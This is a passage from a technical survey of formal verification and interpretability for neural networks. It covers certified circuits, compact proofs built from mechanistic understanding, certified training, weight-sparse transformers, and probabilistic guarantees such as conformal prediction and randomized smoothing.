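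Somani proved the same properties at the scale of GPT-2, for a three-connection quotation circuit on 1,280 prompts. But that circuit belongs to a rebuilt model in which small programs replace some of the attention heads, so the proof does not apply to the original heads.

### Proofs about activation patterns

Verifiers can also prove rules about which neurons are on or off, such as the pattern for the digit 1 that Geng and colleagues found. Such patterns would be confusing if one image could follow two of them. Geng and colleagues proved that no image can do so for the patterns built on the 99% threshold. Some pairs were trivial because one pattern requires a neuron to be on that the other requires to be off. They used the verifier Marabou to prove the rest.

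Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 7,815 follow the pattern for their own digit and 24 follow the pattern for a different one. Geng and colleagues argue that images like those 24 can look ambiguous to people too.

The patterns also exclude many counterexamples. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images known to have counterexamples within 0.05 per pixel. When they considered only altered images that also follow the digit's pattern, Marabou proved all seven robust at 0.05 and six at 0.3. Since the known counterexamples at 0.05 don't follow the pattern, a system could treat any image that breaks it as suspicious, but this would also flag more than a fifth of ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, the patterns had to include neurons that were consistent in only 90% of training images. The proof succeeded for three of seven images at 0.12, and it ruled out only one wrong label for each.

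A rule found by Prophecy, the tool by Gopinath and colleagues, is another example of how samples can mislead. The rule, for the digit 2, made no mistakes on the training images, but about 5% of the test images that fit it were either not 2s or were 2s that the network had mislabelled.

If Marabou can't prove a rule, Prophecy weakens the claim. It first restricts the layer's activations to those of a single training image, then restricts the input to that image too. The last step always succeeds, but it proves no more than running the network once would. Users therefore need to know which region a proved rule covers.

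### What the certificate leaves open

None of these proofs shows that a component has the meaning a person gives it. In the XOR network, a person looking at the circuit v₁ might conclude that the network reads x₂. From the circuit v₂, v₄, they might conclude that it compares the two inputs and then uses x₁ to recover x₂. Both circuits are correct for every input, and neither has an unnecessary component. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes more generally that Hadad and colleagues' method certifies a circuit's behaviour without identifying a unique true circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the discovery method returns the same circuit after limited changes to the dataset, but that circuit may still be only one of several equally faithful ones.

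Hadad and colleagues tried to interpret some components. For a CIFAR-10 image of a bird, the certified circuit included a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. On an altered version of the image, this filter was strongly active below the bird, where much of the alteration was. They suggest that the filter may help keep the circuit stable under such changes, but present this only as an illustration. The verifier proved that the circuit as a whole stays within the tolerance. It did not prove the filter's role, which is their interpretation of a few images. Proving that role would require stating it as a condition on the filter's activations.

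Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied networks trained to stand in for a language model's layers, with only a few neurons active at a time so that people can interpret each one. In five families of models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, changes that hardly affected a text's meaning changed which of these neurons dominated, and therefore the explanation a person would give. Ladner and Althoff use verification to bound how unfaithful such a network can be. A small bound would show that it closely follows the original model, but the names people give its neurons could still be wrong.

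## The case for shortening proofs with understanding

A general verifier searches from a network's weights and a region of inputs, without any account of how the network works. People who hold the second view expect this search to become hopeless on large models and want to replace much of it with an understanding of how the network works. Jason Gross, who earlier helped verify the encryption code behind HTTPS, argues in Daniel Filan's podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) that a reasonably short proof about a network requires understanding it.

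In the running example, the inequality q ≥ p − 0.5 made splits unnecessary. A solver has to search for it, but someone who knows that the second neuron switches on at 0.5 and then grows as fast as the first can write it down.

A *compact proof* uses an account of how a model works to avoid checking every input. Such an account can come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm people can follow. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers small enough to check by brute force as well.

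### A transformer that finds the largest number

The Max-of-K task is to read K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random start, on lists of four numbers. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head. On average, the models got 99.92% of all possible lists right.

The theorem has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

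where t is a list, l is the correct answer, M is the model, f scores the model's output, and E is the average over all lists. Here f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

The proof consists of a program that computes b from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The argument is the same for every model, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much computation the program does.

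The brute-force program runs the model on all 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. That takes about a minute, but every extra number in the list multiplies the time by at least 64, so ten numbers would take about 130,000 years. Twenty numbers would take more than 10²³ years on the same hardware, so Gross's estimate to Filan, that this would need roughly as much computing as training GPT-4, is far too low.

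To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models find the answer. The attention head's QK circuit determines how much attention each number gets, and its OV circuit determines what the head adds to the output for each number it attends to. On average, a number gets 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the head copies whatever it attends to. For the list 5, 9, 12, 7, the 12 gets about 97% of the attention, so the model outputs 12.

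The first shortcut is to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the model gives its answer) and one other. For the list 5, 9, 12, 7, whether 12 beats a particular wrong answer depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each number. Ignoring order, this sum is the average of the sums for 5, 5, 12, 7 and 9, 9, 12, 7, so if the model is right about both of those lists, it must also be right about the original. The proof handles order by assuming the least favourable one. The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and only slowly with the length of the list.

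Gross and colleagues then looked for proofs that don't go through every combination of three numbers. These proofs bound different parts of the model separately, which can make the overall bound much less accurate. Suppose one part contributes y, with y between 0 and 1, and another contributes −y plus an error of at most 0.1 in either direction. The total is never below −0.1. Bounding the parts separately gives 0 + (−1.1) = −1.1, as if y could be 0 and 1 at once. If the proof first moves the average of the second part, −y, into the first part, the bound is −0.1. Gross and colleagues used their knowledge of which quantities barely affect each part of the model to decide where to apply this "mean+diff trick".

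They tried 102 proof strategies, and the table gives averages over the 151 models for five of them. "Unexplained numbers" is the number of values someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully if the explanation were correct.

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
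| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with the mean+diff trick | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without it | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. It still leaves about 787,000 lists unproved, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. The later steps gain much less. Simplifying the attention calculation even took more operations at this size, and the proof still had to multiply out the matrices of the OV circuit, partly because Gross and colleagues didn't fully understand how the circuit copies.

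They also found that better explanations tend to give tighter bounds. The attention scores for all pairs of numbers form a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. Almost all of it follows one pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number receiving attention. The strength of this pattern averages about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next strongest. Some proofs use only this pattern and treat the rest of the table as error. These proofs tended to guarantee higher accuracy for models in which the pattern was more dominant. Even in the type of proof with the clearest trend, though, the pattern's dominance accounted for only 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between models.

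### Small errors that add up

When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on a number's position in the list, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so this part does nothing useful in practice. A proof still has to show that it does no harm on any list. They call such parts "structureless noise" and consider them a key obstacle to compact proofs.

Suppose the leftovers in a model add 100 terms to an output, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and their total is typically about 0.1 from zero. A proof that doesn't use the signs must allow for a total as far from zero as 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5 before the terms are added, the model will almost never make a mistake, but the proof fails. Adding up the actual terms would show whether the model is right on one input, but doing so for every input is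 brute force.

Multiplication makes the problem worse. The attention table is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues replaced each one with its main pattern, the individual errors were small. But the bound that allowed for the worst combination of these errors was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. In this model, they could multiply the matrices out and measure the error directly. That isn't possible in larger networks, which have nonlinear functions between their matrices.

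Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, believes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, and sees compact proofs as a starting point for alternatives such as heuristic estimates. Gross is more hopeful, and told Filan that he had found no fundamental obstacle, provided people are willing to change the networks so that whatever cancels by chance cancels systematically instead.

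### Adding on a circle and rearranging five objects

The Max-of-K transformers have no MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that sit between attention layers in most transformers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a transformer with an MLP layer of 512 ReLUs. The transformer adds two numbers, with totals starting again from 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, but they had treated the MLP layer as a black box.

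Yip and colleagues discovered that the layer approximates the area under a curve. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the area is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area.

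This reduces a question about 512 neurons to how well rectangles fit a curve. The slope of the curve has a known limit, so the widths and positions of the rectangles give an error bound that holds for all inputs. For the four frequencies in the main model, the bound was 48% to 70% of the typical area, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Rectangles that are too tall partly cancel those that are too short, but Yip and colleagues had no computationally efficient way to prove how much. The result also covers only the approximation inside the MLP layer and doesn't guarantee that the network adds correctly.

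In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved accuracy for networks that receive two rearrangements of five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had proposed different explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and used it to build an idealised version of each network.

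In the idealised network, the score of a possible answer depends only on how it relates to the correct one. If this network is right about one input, it is right about all 14,400, so a single run is enough to check them all. The proof then bounds the differences between the idealised network and the real one. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network, and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network is right too. The method is sound even if the explanation is wrong, because a bad explanation only makes the differences larger.

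Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. They examined the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not match their explanation. Some lacked neurons that the explanation requires. For the other 55, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%. So most of the failed proofs revealed a gap in their understanding.

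Wu and colleagues also tried to turn one of the earlier explanations into a proof, but it guaranteed 0% for every network. The team that proposed the explanation had tested it by altering parts of a network and observing the effect. The same alterations gave results that pointed in the same direction on a network the explanation can't describe, so the original test was weak evidence for it. Wu and colleagues add that a guarantee of 0% doesn't show an explanation is false, since they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when turning it into a proof.

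In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity. They consider compact proofs promising because the proofs reflect many of these criteria. Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements, so this isn't an outside assessment.

### From toy tasks to a small language model

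People had to write each of these proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a general recipe, which starts from a *crosscoder*. This is a separate network trained to describe the activations in all of a model's layers with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The recipe treats this description as if it were the model, then bounds how far the two can drift apart. The bound after each layer is

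new error = s × old error + δ

where s is the most that the layer can stretch a difference and δ is the error that the layer's own description adds. If δ is 0.01 and s is 2, the error bound after ten layers is 10.23. If s is 1, it is only 0.1.

The recipe saves computation only if the proof can go through features one at a time instead of inputs. But features interact in ReLUs. If one feature contributes 1 to a neuron's pre-activation and another contributes −1, their sum is 0 and the neuron outputs 0. Applying the ReLU to each contribution separately gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The proof therefore uses the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and counts the others as error.

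*Interactions between crosscoder features* tests this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. On average, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of a neuron's total input from all features. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80% when its reconstruction error was allowed to rise by 20%. As Gross had predicted in 2025, the errors are still too large for a useful guarantee about the whole model, but the bounds for a single MLP layer are tight enough to exclude some possibilities.

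So far, the complete proofs of accuracy are for toy tasks. For language models, even small ones, the recipe mainly helps researchers find where their explanation is incomplete.

### Replacing the network with code

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed going further by extracting what a network has learned as readable code, then proving things about the code. For the running example, the code would list the three cases of the hand calculation, which show that the result never exceeds 0.5. This proof covers the network only if the code and the network always agree, and checking that takes the same three cases as the original proof. For a large network, the comparison suffers from the same accumulated errors as before.

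The alternative is to run the code and discard the network. Nobody then has to prove that the two agree, but the code must do the job well enough by itself. Eric Michaud and colleagues have automated the extraction of code from small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. Gross and colleagues describe their own Max-of-K transformers as significantly larger than those networks. Somani partly applied the same idea by rebuilding a language model with small programs in place of some attention heads.

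Where the stakes are high, Gross favours replacing a messy system with one that is easier to prove things about. He would simplify the original, learn what he can from it, and have an AI system write a new version that follows the same principles. In many cases he would skip the network and have a general coding model write an ordinary program for the task. Filan objected that people still land planes and direct air traffic, partly because nobody has managed to write programs that do it as well. Some tasks may need a system too messy for proofs. Gross conceded that this was plausible, but thought future AI systems might be able to explain such systems well enough to prove things about them.

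### Having AI systems write the proofs

Compact proofs take a great deal of expert labour, so their supporters hope that AI systems will do the work. The slides for the Topos Institute's talk *Compact Proofs* (2024) list automation as one reason to measure understanding. When one language model labels another's neurons, it is hard to tell how far to trust the labels. A proof's length and the tightness of its bound provide a score that is much harder to inflate with a plausible but wrong explanation.

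This works only if a computer checks the proof. Proof assistants are programs that can do this if every step is written in a formal language. In the Max-of-K study, a program computed the bound, but people wrote the argument for its soundness on paper. An AI system would have to supply both the program and a soundness argument that a proof assistant accepts.

In early 2025, Gross judged that the leading language models could already write simple proofs about software if given similar examples and the proof assistant's error messages. He saw the remaining difficulties as mostly engineering. Models had been trained on far less material on proof assistants than on ordinary programming, and a proof with one small mistake is worthless. Proofs about software are also typically 10 to 100 times as long as the code. Linux has about 30 million lines, so a proof about all of it could run to 3 billion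 lines. Proof assistants can also be extremely slow. In his doctoral thesis, Gross calculated that one check would take more than 4,000 millennia. He and Rajashree Agrawal, his co-author on the Max-of-K study, were founding a start-up to work on these problems.

All this concerns programs that people or AI systems have written, and the structure of those programs already suggests why they work. For a trained network, the AI system would first have to discover why it works. Vibecheck, the verifier that Claude Code largely wrote, shows that AI systems can also help by building better tools for general search.

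A proof written by an AI system might also be correct but incomprehensible. Gross replies that a short enough proof would at least show that a short explanation exists, and people could then focus on translating it.

### What remains for the solver to do

Compact proofs mostly move the search to an earlier stage rather than removing it. Gross counts only the time needed to check a proof, not the time spent finding it, which includes studying a network for months or training a crosscoder. That is reasonable for measuring understanding, but the effort of finding the proof matters just as much to someone who wants a guarantee about a new model.

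The checking also uses a verifier's two basic techniques, case splitting and bound propagation. The cubic proof goes through a long list of cases, and the crosscoder recipe carries error limits from layer to layer. Understanding determines which cases to distinguish and which quantities to keep together, but something still has to compute the bounds. Better solvers could therefore make compact proofs tighter, and a good explanation could give a solver inequalities like q ≥ p − 0.5 that it might never find by itself.

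It is unclear how much work understanding saves compared with a good verifier. Gross and colleagues and Wu and colleagues measured their savings against brute force, which no modern verifier uses. A fairer test would give α,β-CROWN the same networks and theorems. These theorems are about accuracy over every possible input, so the verifier would have to divide the inputs into regions and add up the results.

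The theorems also allow some failures, unlike the queries that verifiers usually answer. A 95% guarantee doesn't specify which 5% of inputs may fail. Gross points out that a compact proof already divides the inputs into cases, so it can weight dangerous cases more heavily or require that none of them fail. The method stays the same, but the bounds may become much worse.

Gross himself does not expect compact proofs about today's deployed models as they are. He thinks proofs may be possible where the stakes are high enough for developers to accept extra costs and retrain a model to match the part of it that people understand. In some projects he advises, researchers are already trying to fine-tune networks to suppress the noise that makes proofs fail.

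## The case for training networks that are easier to check

Gross's idea of retraining a model before proving anything about it leads to the third view. Its supporters would choose the training method or architecture so that proofs take little computation, instead of building solvers for the networks that ordinary training produces. The Relusplitter benchmark gives this view some support, since it shows that two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify.

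### Training on the bounds a verifier will use

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. *Certified training* adds a second loss based on guaranteed bounds. The simplest version uses interval arithmetic to bound every label's score over a small box around each training input, and minimises

L = (1 − κ)·ℓ(s, y) + κ·ℓ(s_worst, y)

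Here y is the correct label, s holds the scores for the unaltered input, ℓ is the usual loss for classifiers, and κ sets the balance between the two terms. s_worst combines the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible score for every other label.

Suppose the correct label scores 3 and the only other label scores 1.75. Over the box, the bounds allow 2 to 4 for the correct label and 1 to 2.5 for the other. The usual loss is ln(1 + e^(wrong − right)), which gives 0.25 for the actual scores. The worst-case loss uses 2 for the correct label and 2.5 for the other, which gives 0.97, even if no single input produces both scores. Training lowers the worst-case loss by pushing the two ranges apart. Once the correct label's lower limit is above the other's upper limit, interval arithmetic alone proves that the label can't change, so the verifier doesn't need to split the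 problem into cases. Each new input still needs its own check, but that takes little more computation than running the network.

The running example shows how this can harm accuracy. The true maximum of f = p − 2q is 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1. Training could lower this limit to 0.6 by multiplying the whole function by 0.6, which would also lower the true maximum to 0.3. The original function already satisfied the property, so the training would shrink the network's output only to make the proof easier.

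Set-based training tries to avoid some of this loss with tighter bounds. CORA, the verifier from the Technical University of Munich, can train networks with *zonotopes*, sets that record how each neuron depends on shared quantities such as the input. In the running example, a zonotope gives

p = 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25 and q = 0.25x + 0.0625 ± 0.1875

In p − 2q the x terms cancel, leaving 0.125 ± 0.625. The upper limit is 0.75 instead of 1, which reduces the pressure to shrink the function during training.

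Another approach penalises unstable neurons directly. Kai Xiao and Vincent Tjeng, who had both worked on the integer-programming verifier, proposed such a penalty with other colleagues in 2018. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, it is

−tanh(1 + l·u)

The product l·u is negative if the neuron is unstable and positive if it is always on or always off. The first neuron in the running example has l = −1 and u = 1, so its penalty is 0. A neuron with limits of 0.5 and 2 has a penalty of −0.96, which is better because training minimises the total loss. Each neuron that becomes stable removes a possible split. It also makes the network closer to linear within the region, which does little harm in a tiny box around one image but would seriously restrict the network over a wide range of inputs.

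These methods therefore make some queries easier to check than others. A network whose neurons are stable within 0.01 of each training image may still have many unstable neurons in the wider regions that a useful claim about a circuit would need to cover.

### Mixed results from the competition

Training can greatly affect how long a network takes to verify. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with the same architecture, and one took almost 40 times as long to verify as the other.

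The CORA team designed a benchmark to study this effect. It uses a single architecture, with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, and the datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The team trained networks on each dataset in three ways, with ordinary training, interval bounds and set-based training. It set a short time limit, arguing that verification lasting days is hard to justify. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 85% of the queries, with 22 proofs and 131 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA settled between 79% and 84%.

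The competition's table pools the three training methods, so it can't show which one made verification easiest. The percentages imply 180 queries in total, 131 of which produced counterexamples. If each method accounts for 60 queries, at most 60 of the counterexamples come from networks with ordinary training, and at least 71 come from networks trained to be robust. Either the perturbations were too large for these networks, or the training did not make them robust enough.

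Unlike certified training, adversarial training searches for an input that the network gets wrong and trains on it. The search may miss the worst input, so success in training doesn't guarantee that the network is robust. The two sentence classifiers in safeNLP had adversarial training on the same kind of boxes that the benchmark uses, but more than half of the benchmark's boxes still contained a counterexample. One of the competition's two vision transformers combines both methods by adding an interval loss with a weight of 0.01 to adversarial training. It classifies 62.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 59.8% for the other, but the two also differ in their number of layers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the interval loss.

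The loss in accuracy is clearer in comparison with ordinary networks, the best of which classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For one of the robustly trained networks that Kaulen tested, α,β-CROWN could have certified at most 72.6% of the images, even with unlimited time. The certified share is a stricter measure than accuracy, because the label must also stay correct under every change of up to 2/255. Still, someone who needs a proof for each decision would lack one for more than a quarter of the images, even though most people wouldn't notice a change that small.

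### Architectures with parts that can be checked separately

A network's structure can also make proofs easier, whatever its weights are. One example is the *two-level lattice* network, which computes several linear functions, takes the smallest value within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minimums. The running example can be written in this form:

f(x) = max(0, min(x, 1 − x))

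The output exceeds 0.6 only if every function in some group exceeds 0.6. The first group contains only the constant 0, so it can't meet this condition. The second can't either, because x and 1 − x can't both exceed 0.6. Proving the property this way takes one small linear program per group and no splitting, though proving a lower limit can be harder. In the 2025 competition, five general verifiers settled all 32 queries about such networks. But those networks have only two inputs, and James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, who proposed the benchmark, generated them at random. The results show that the structure suits verification, but they don't show that such networks learn useful tasks well.

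*Neural additive models* are a more practical example. Each feature has its own small network, and the model adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The score 2·x₁ + x₂ − x₃ from the section on explanations has this form, with straight lines in place of the small networks. Freeing x₁ could lower the score by 2 whatever happened to x₂ and x₃, so the effects add up. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* uses this additivity to find the smallest possible sufficient explanation, a task that can take exponentially many queries for a general network. A verifier bounds how far each feature can move the score towards the opposite decision, and narrows the bounds only until it can rank the features. The algorithm then uses binary search to find how many of the features with the smallest effects it can free. The resulting explanation is the smallest possible because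 swapping a fixed feature for one with a larger effect can never make an explanation fail.

The paper compares this algorithm with the deletion algorithm on three datasets about breast cancer and credit. Both algorithms ran on the same additive models and used α,β-CROWN. The deletion algorithm tried the least sensitive features first.

| Dataset | Additive algorithm: features | Additive algorithm: time | Deletion: features | Deletion: time |
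|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 36 s | 16.3 | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 s | 3.8 | 408 s |
| HELOC | 5.6 | 318 s | 9.5 | 250 s |

The additive algorithm was slower on HELOC, a dataset about home loans, but found much smaller explanations.

People usually interpret an additive model by plotting each small network's output. Although each plot has only one variable, it can miss a narrow dip between two samples, which is enough to make an explanation fail. To test this approach, the paper replaced every query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. α,β-CROWN could verify only 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit dataset and 25% on HELOC.

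An additive model can't learn that one feature matters only in combination with another. For example, a pixel's brightness is almost useless for telling whether an image shows a dog unless the model compares it with neighbouring pixels. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* therefore adds small networks that take several features at once, and proves that finding the smallest explanation can then again take exponentially many queries, even with a fixed limit on the number of features per small network.

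The difficulty comes from features that appear in more than one term. Suppose the terms f₁₂ and f₂₃ both depend on x₂. When x₂ is 0 they contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1 they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so x₂ can safely vary. A method that bounds each term separately uses −2 for both and gets −4, as if x₂ could be 0 and 1 at once. The paper suggests bounding the terms separately as one way to handle the difficulty, since an explanation that passes is still correct, but it may contain more features than necessary.

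The other option is to let features interact only within small groups that share no features. The algorithm can then treat each group as one term and still find the smallest explanation. On all nine datasets, its explanations were smaller on average than the deletion algorithm's, and it was faster on seven. For HELOC, they contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% or 62% for deletion, depending on the order. The restricted models lost little accuracy. On seven of the nine datasets, they were at least as accurate as models that allowed every pair of features to interact. On a bicycle rental dataset, letting up to four features interact instead of two raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but made the search much harder to complete. All nine datasets are tables with named columns, so the results don't show that small groups would be enough for images or text.

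Self-explaining networks output the features behind each prediction as an explanation. Training can reward explanations that are small and appear sufficient, but it doesn't prove that they are sufficient. A verifier would still have to check the features, though this takes one query instead of one for every feature.

### Transformers with most of their connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, forcing most weights to be zero to make the models easier to understand. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

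They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other component was frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

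The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, so a proof about the full model would have to account for the other 32. By comparison, a single neuron in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 1,536 connections. Other circuits are more complicated. The main components of the circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 connections, and components left out of the simplified description have another 1,217.

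The bracket circuit also shows how understanding a model can expose a failure that ordinary tests miss. The circuit decides whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Suppose the average must exceed 0.1, and two brackets each contribute 1. The average is 0.2 in a text of 10 tokens, which is enough, but only 0.04 in a text of 50. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

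*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights, including those of one of OpenAI's sparse models. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, so the share of all weights that it counts as interpretable is less informative.

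Both studies rely on experiments rather than proofs. Gao and colleagues confirmed that removing a circuit severely harms performance on its task, but they acknowledge that freezing the other components at their averages is an imperfect test. Hadad and colleagues have proofs that cover continuous regions, but only for small vision networks. A natural next step would be to attempt such proofs on sparse transformers. With fewer connections, fewer errors can add up in a bound, and Somani's solver proof about quotation marks suggests a first property to try. But sparse transformers still contain attention, so a verifier would have to bound products and softmax.

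### Could anyone afford this for a leading model?

Developers don't train leading models in any of these ways, and they have good reasons not to. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run. They expect some improvement but think such models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

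One reply is that only small, critical components need proofs. safeNLP suggests using verified classifiers to filter what goes into a larger language system. This is feasible, and in a controller or a collision avoidance system, the small network may be the part that matters most. But verifying the filter doesn't show what happens inside the larger model, which is what model introspection is meant to reveal.

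Gao and colleagues respond differently, by training a sparse model as a readable stand-in for an existing dense one. *Bridges* at each layer translate activations in both directions between the two models, and they train the pair to give the dense model's answers even when part of the computation runs in the sparse model. In one test, they edited the sparse model's activations to represent a single quotation mark instead of a double one. When they translated the edit back, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon.

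These tests suggest that the two models represent some things similarly, but a proof about the sparse model wouldn't automatically apply to the dense one. Someone would also have to bound the difference between them for every input in the region, and small errors could again add up until the bound is useless. Gao and colleagues describe the bridges as preliminary and don't claim such a bound. They suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. That might reduce the computation enough to make the method practical for a leading model, but the findings would apply only to the kinds of text used in training.

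## The case for guarantees weaker than proof

Solvers, compact proofs and checkable networks are all meant to guarantee statements about many inputs at once, with no exceptions beyond those the theorem allows. Supporters of the fourth view give up that certainty. Some accept a failure rate measured on random inputs, which works for networks of any size because it only requires running them. Others want to replace the proof with a reasoned estimate that may later turn out to be wrong.

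### How much a run of passed tests establishes

Suppose a property fails on a fraction p of all inputs, and someone tests n inputs drawn independently at random. All n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

If a network passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, for example, the failure rate is below 1% at that confidence, because a network with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network.

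In the running example, the property f(x) ≤ 0.45 fails for x between 0.45 and 0.55, which is 5% of the interval from −1 to 1. Eleven evenly spaced tests missed this region. Eleven random tests would miss it 57% of the time, and 300 random tests would miss it about twice in ten million attempts.

Hadad and colleagues' sampled circuits had to agree with the network on three images, and by the same formula, three passes rule out only failure rates above 63%. The GPT-2 head passed on all 60 sentences, so its failure rate is below 5% if the 60 were a random sample of such sentences.

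This kind of bound requires the tests to come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive later. If a user only enters values between 0.45 and 0.55, the property above fails every time. The bound also requires the claim to be fixed before testing. Suppose a search tries 1,000 circuits, each wrong on 1% of inputs, and keeps any that pass 300 tests. About 49 will pass by luck, so a circuit found using one set of samples needs to be confirmed on a fresh set.

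Conformal methods use the same reasoning to set an upper limit on a network's output. If we run the network on 99 random inputs and take the largest output as the limit, the output for a further input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the limit at most 1% of the time. This figure is an average over all possible sets of 99 inputs, and an unlucky set gives a limit that is too low. For one particular set, we can claim with 95% confidence only that at most 3% of inputs produce outputs above the limit, which is the 3/n rule again. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses both a violation rate and a confidence level to check neural networks that mark out the safe states of a controlled system.

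A network with many outputs needs a box instead of a single limit. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes a method that uses two batches of samples. The training batch can come from any distribution within the input region, but the calibration batch, which provides the guarantee, must come from the distribution the guarantee covers. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a conformal mode in the verifier NNV for problems where exact verification would take too much computation.

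The choice of distribution matters a great deal when many inputs vary. Suppose a score is the sum of the changes to 784 pixels, each between −0.05 and 0.05. An attacker who chooses the changes can move the score by up to 39.2. Random changes mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.8, so a conformal limit based on 1,000 random samples would be around 2.6. That limit is sound for random noise, but the attacker can easily exceed it.

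### Noise as a defence against chosen changes

Randomized smoothing does protect against chosen changes, but it does so by replacing the classifier. The new classifier g runs the original classifier f on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c)

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability of the top label and p_B an upper limit for the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that g gives the same label for every change whose Euclidean length is less than

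R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

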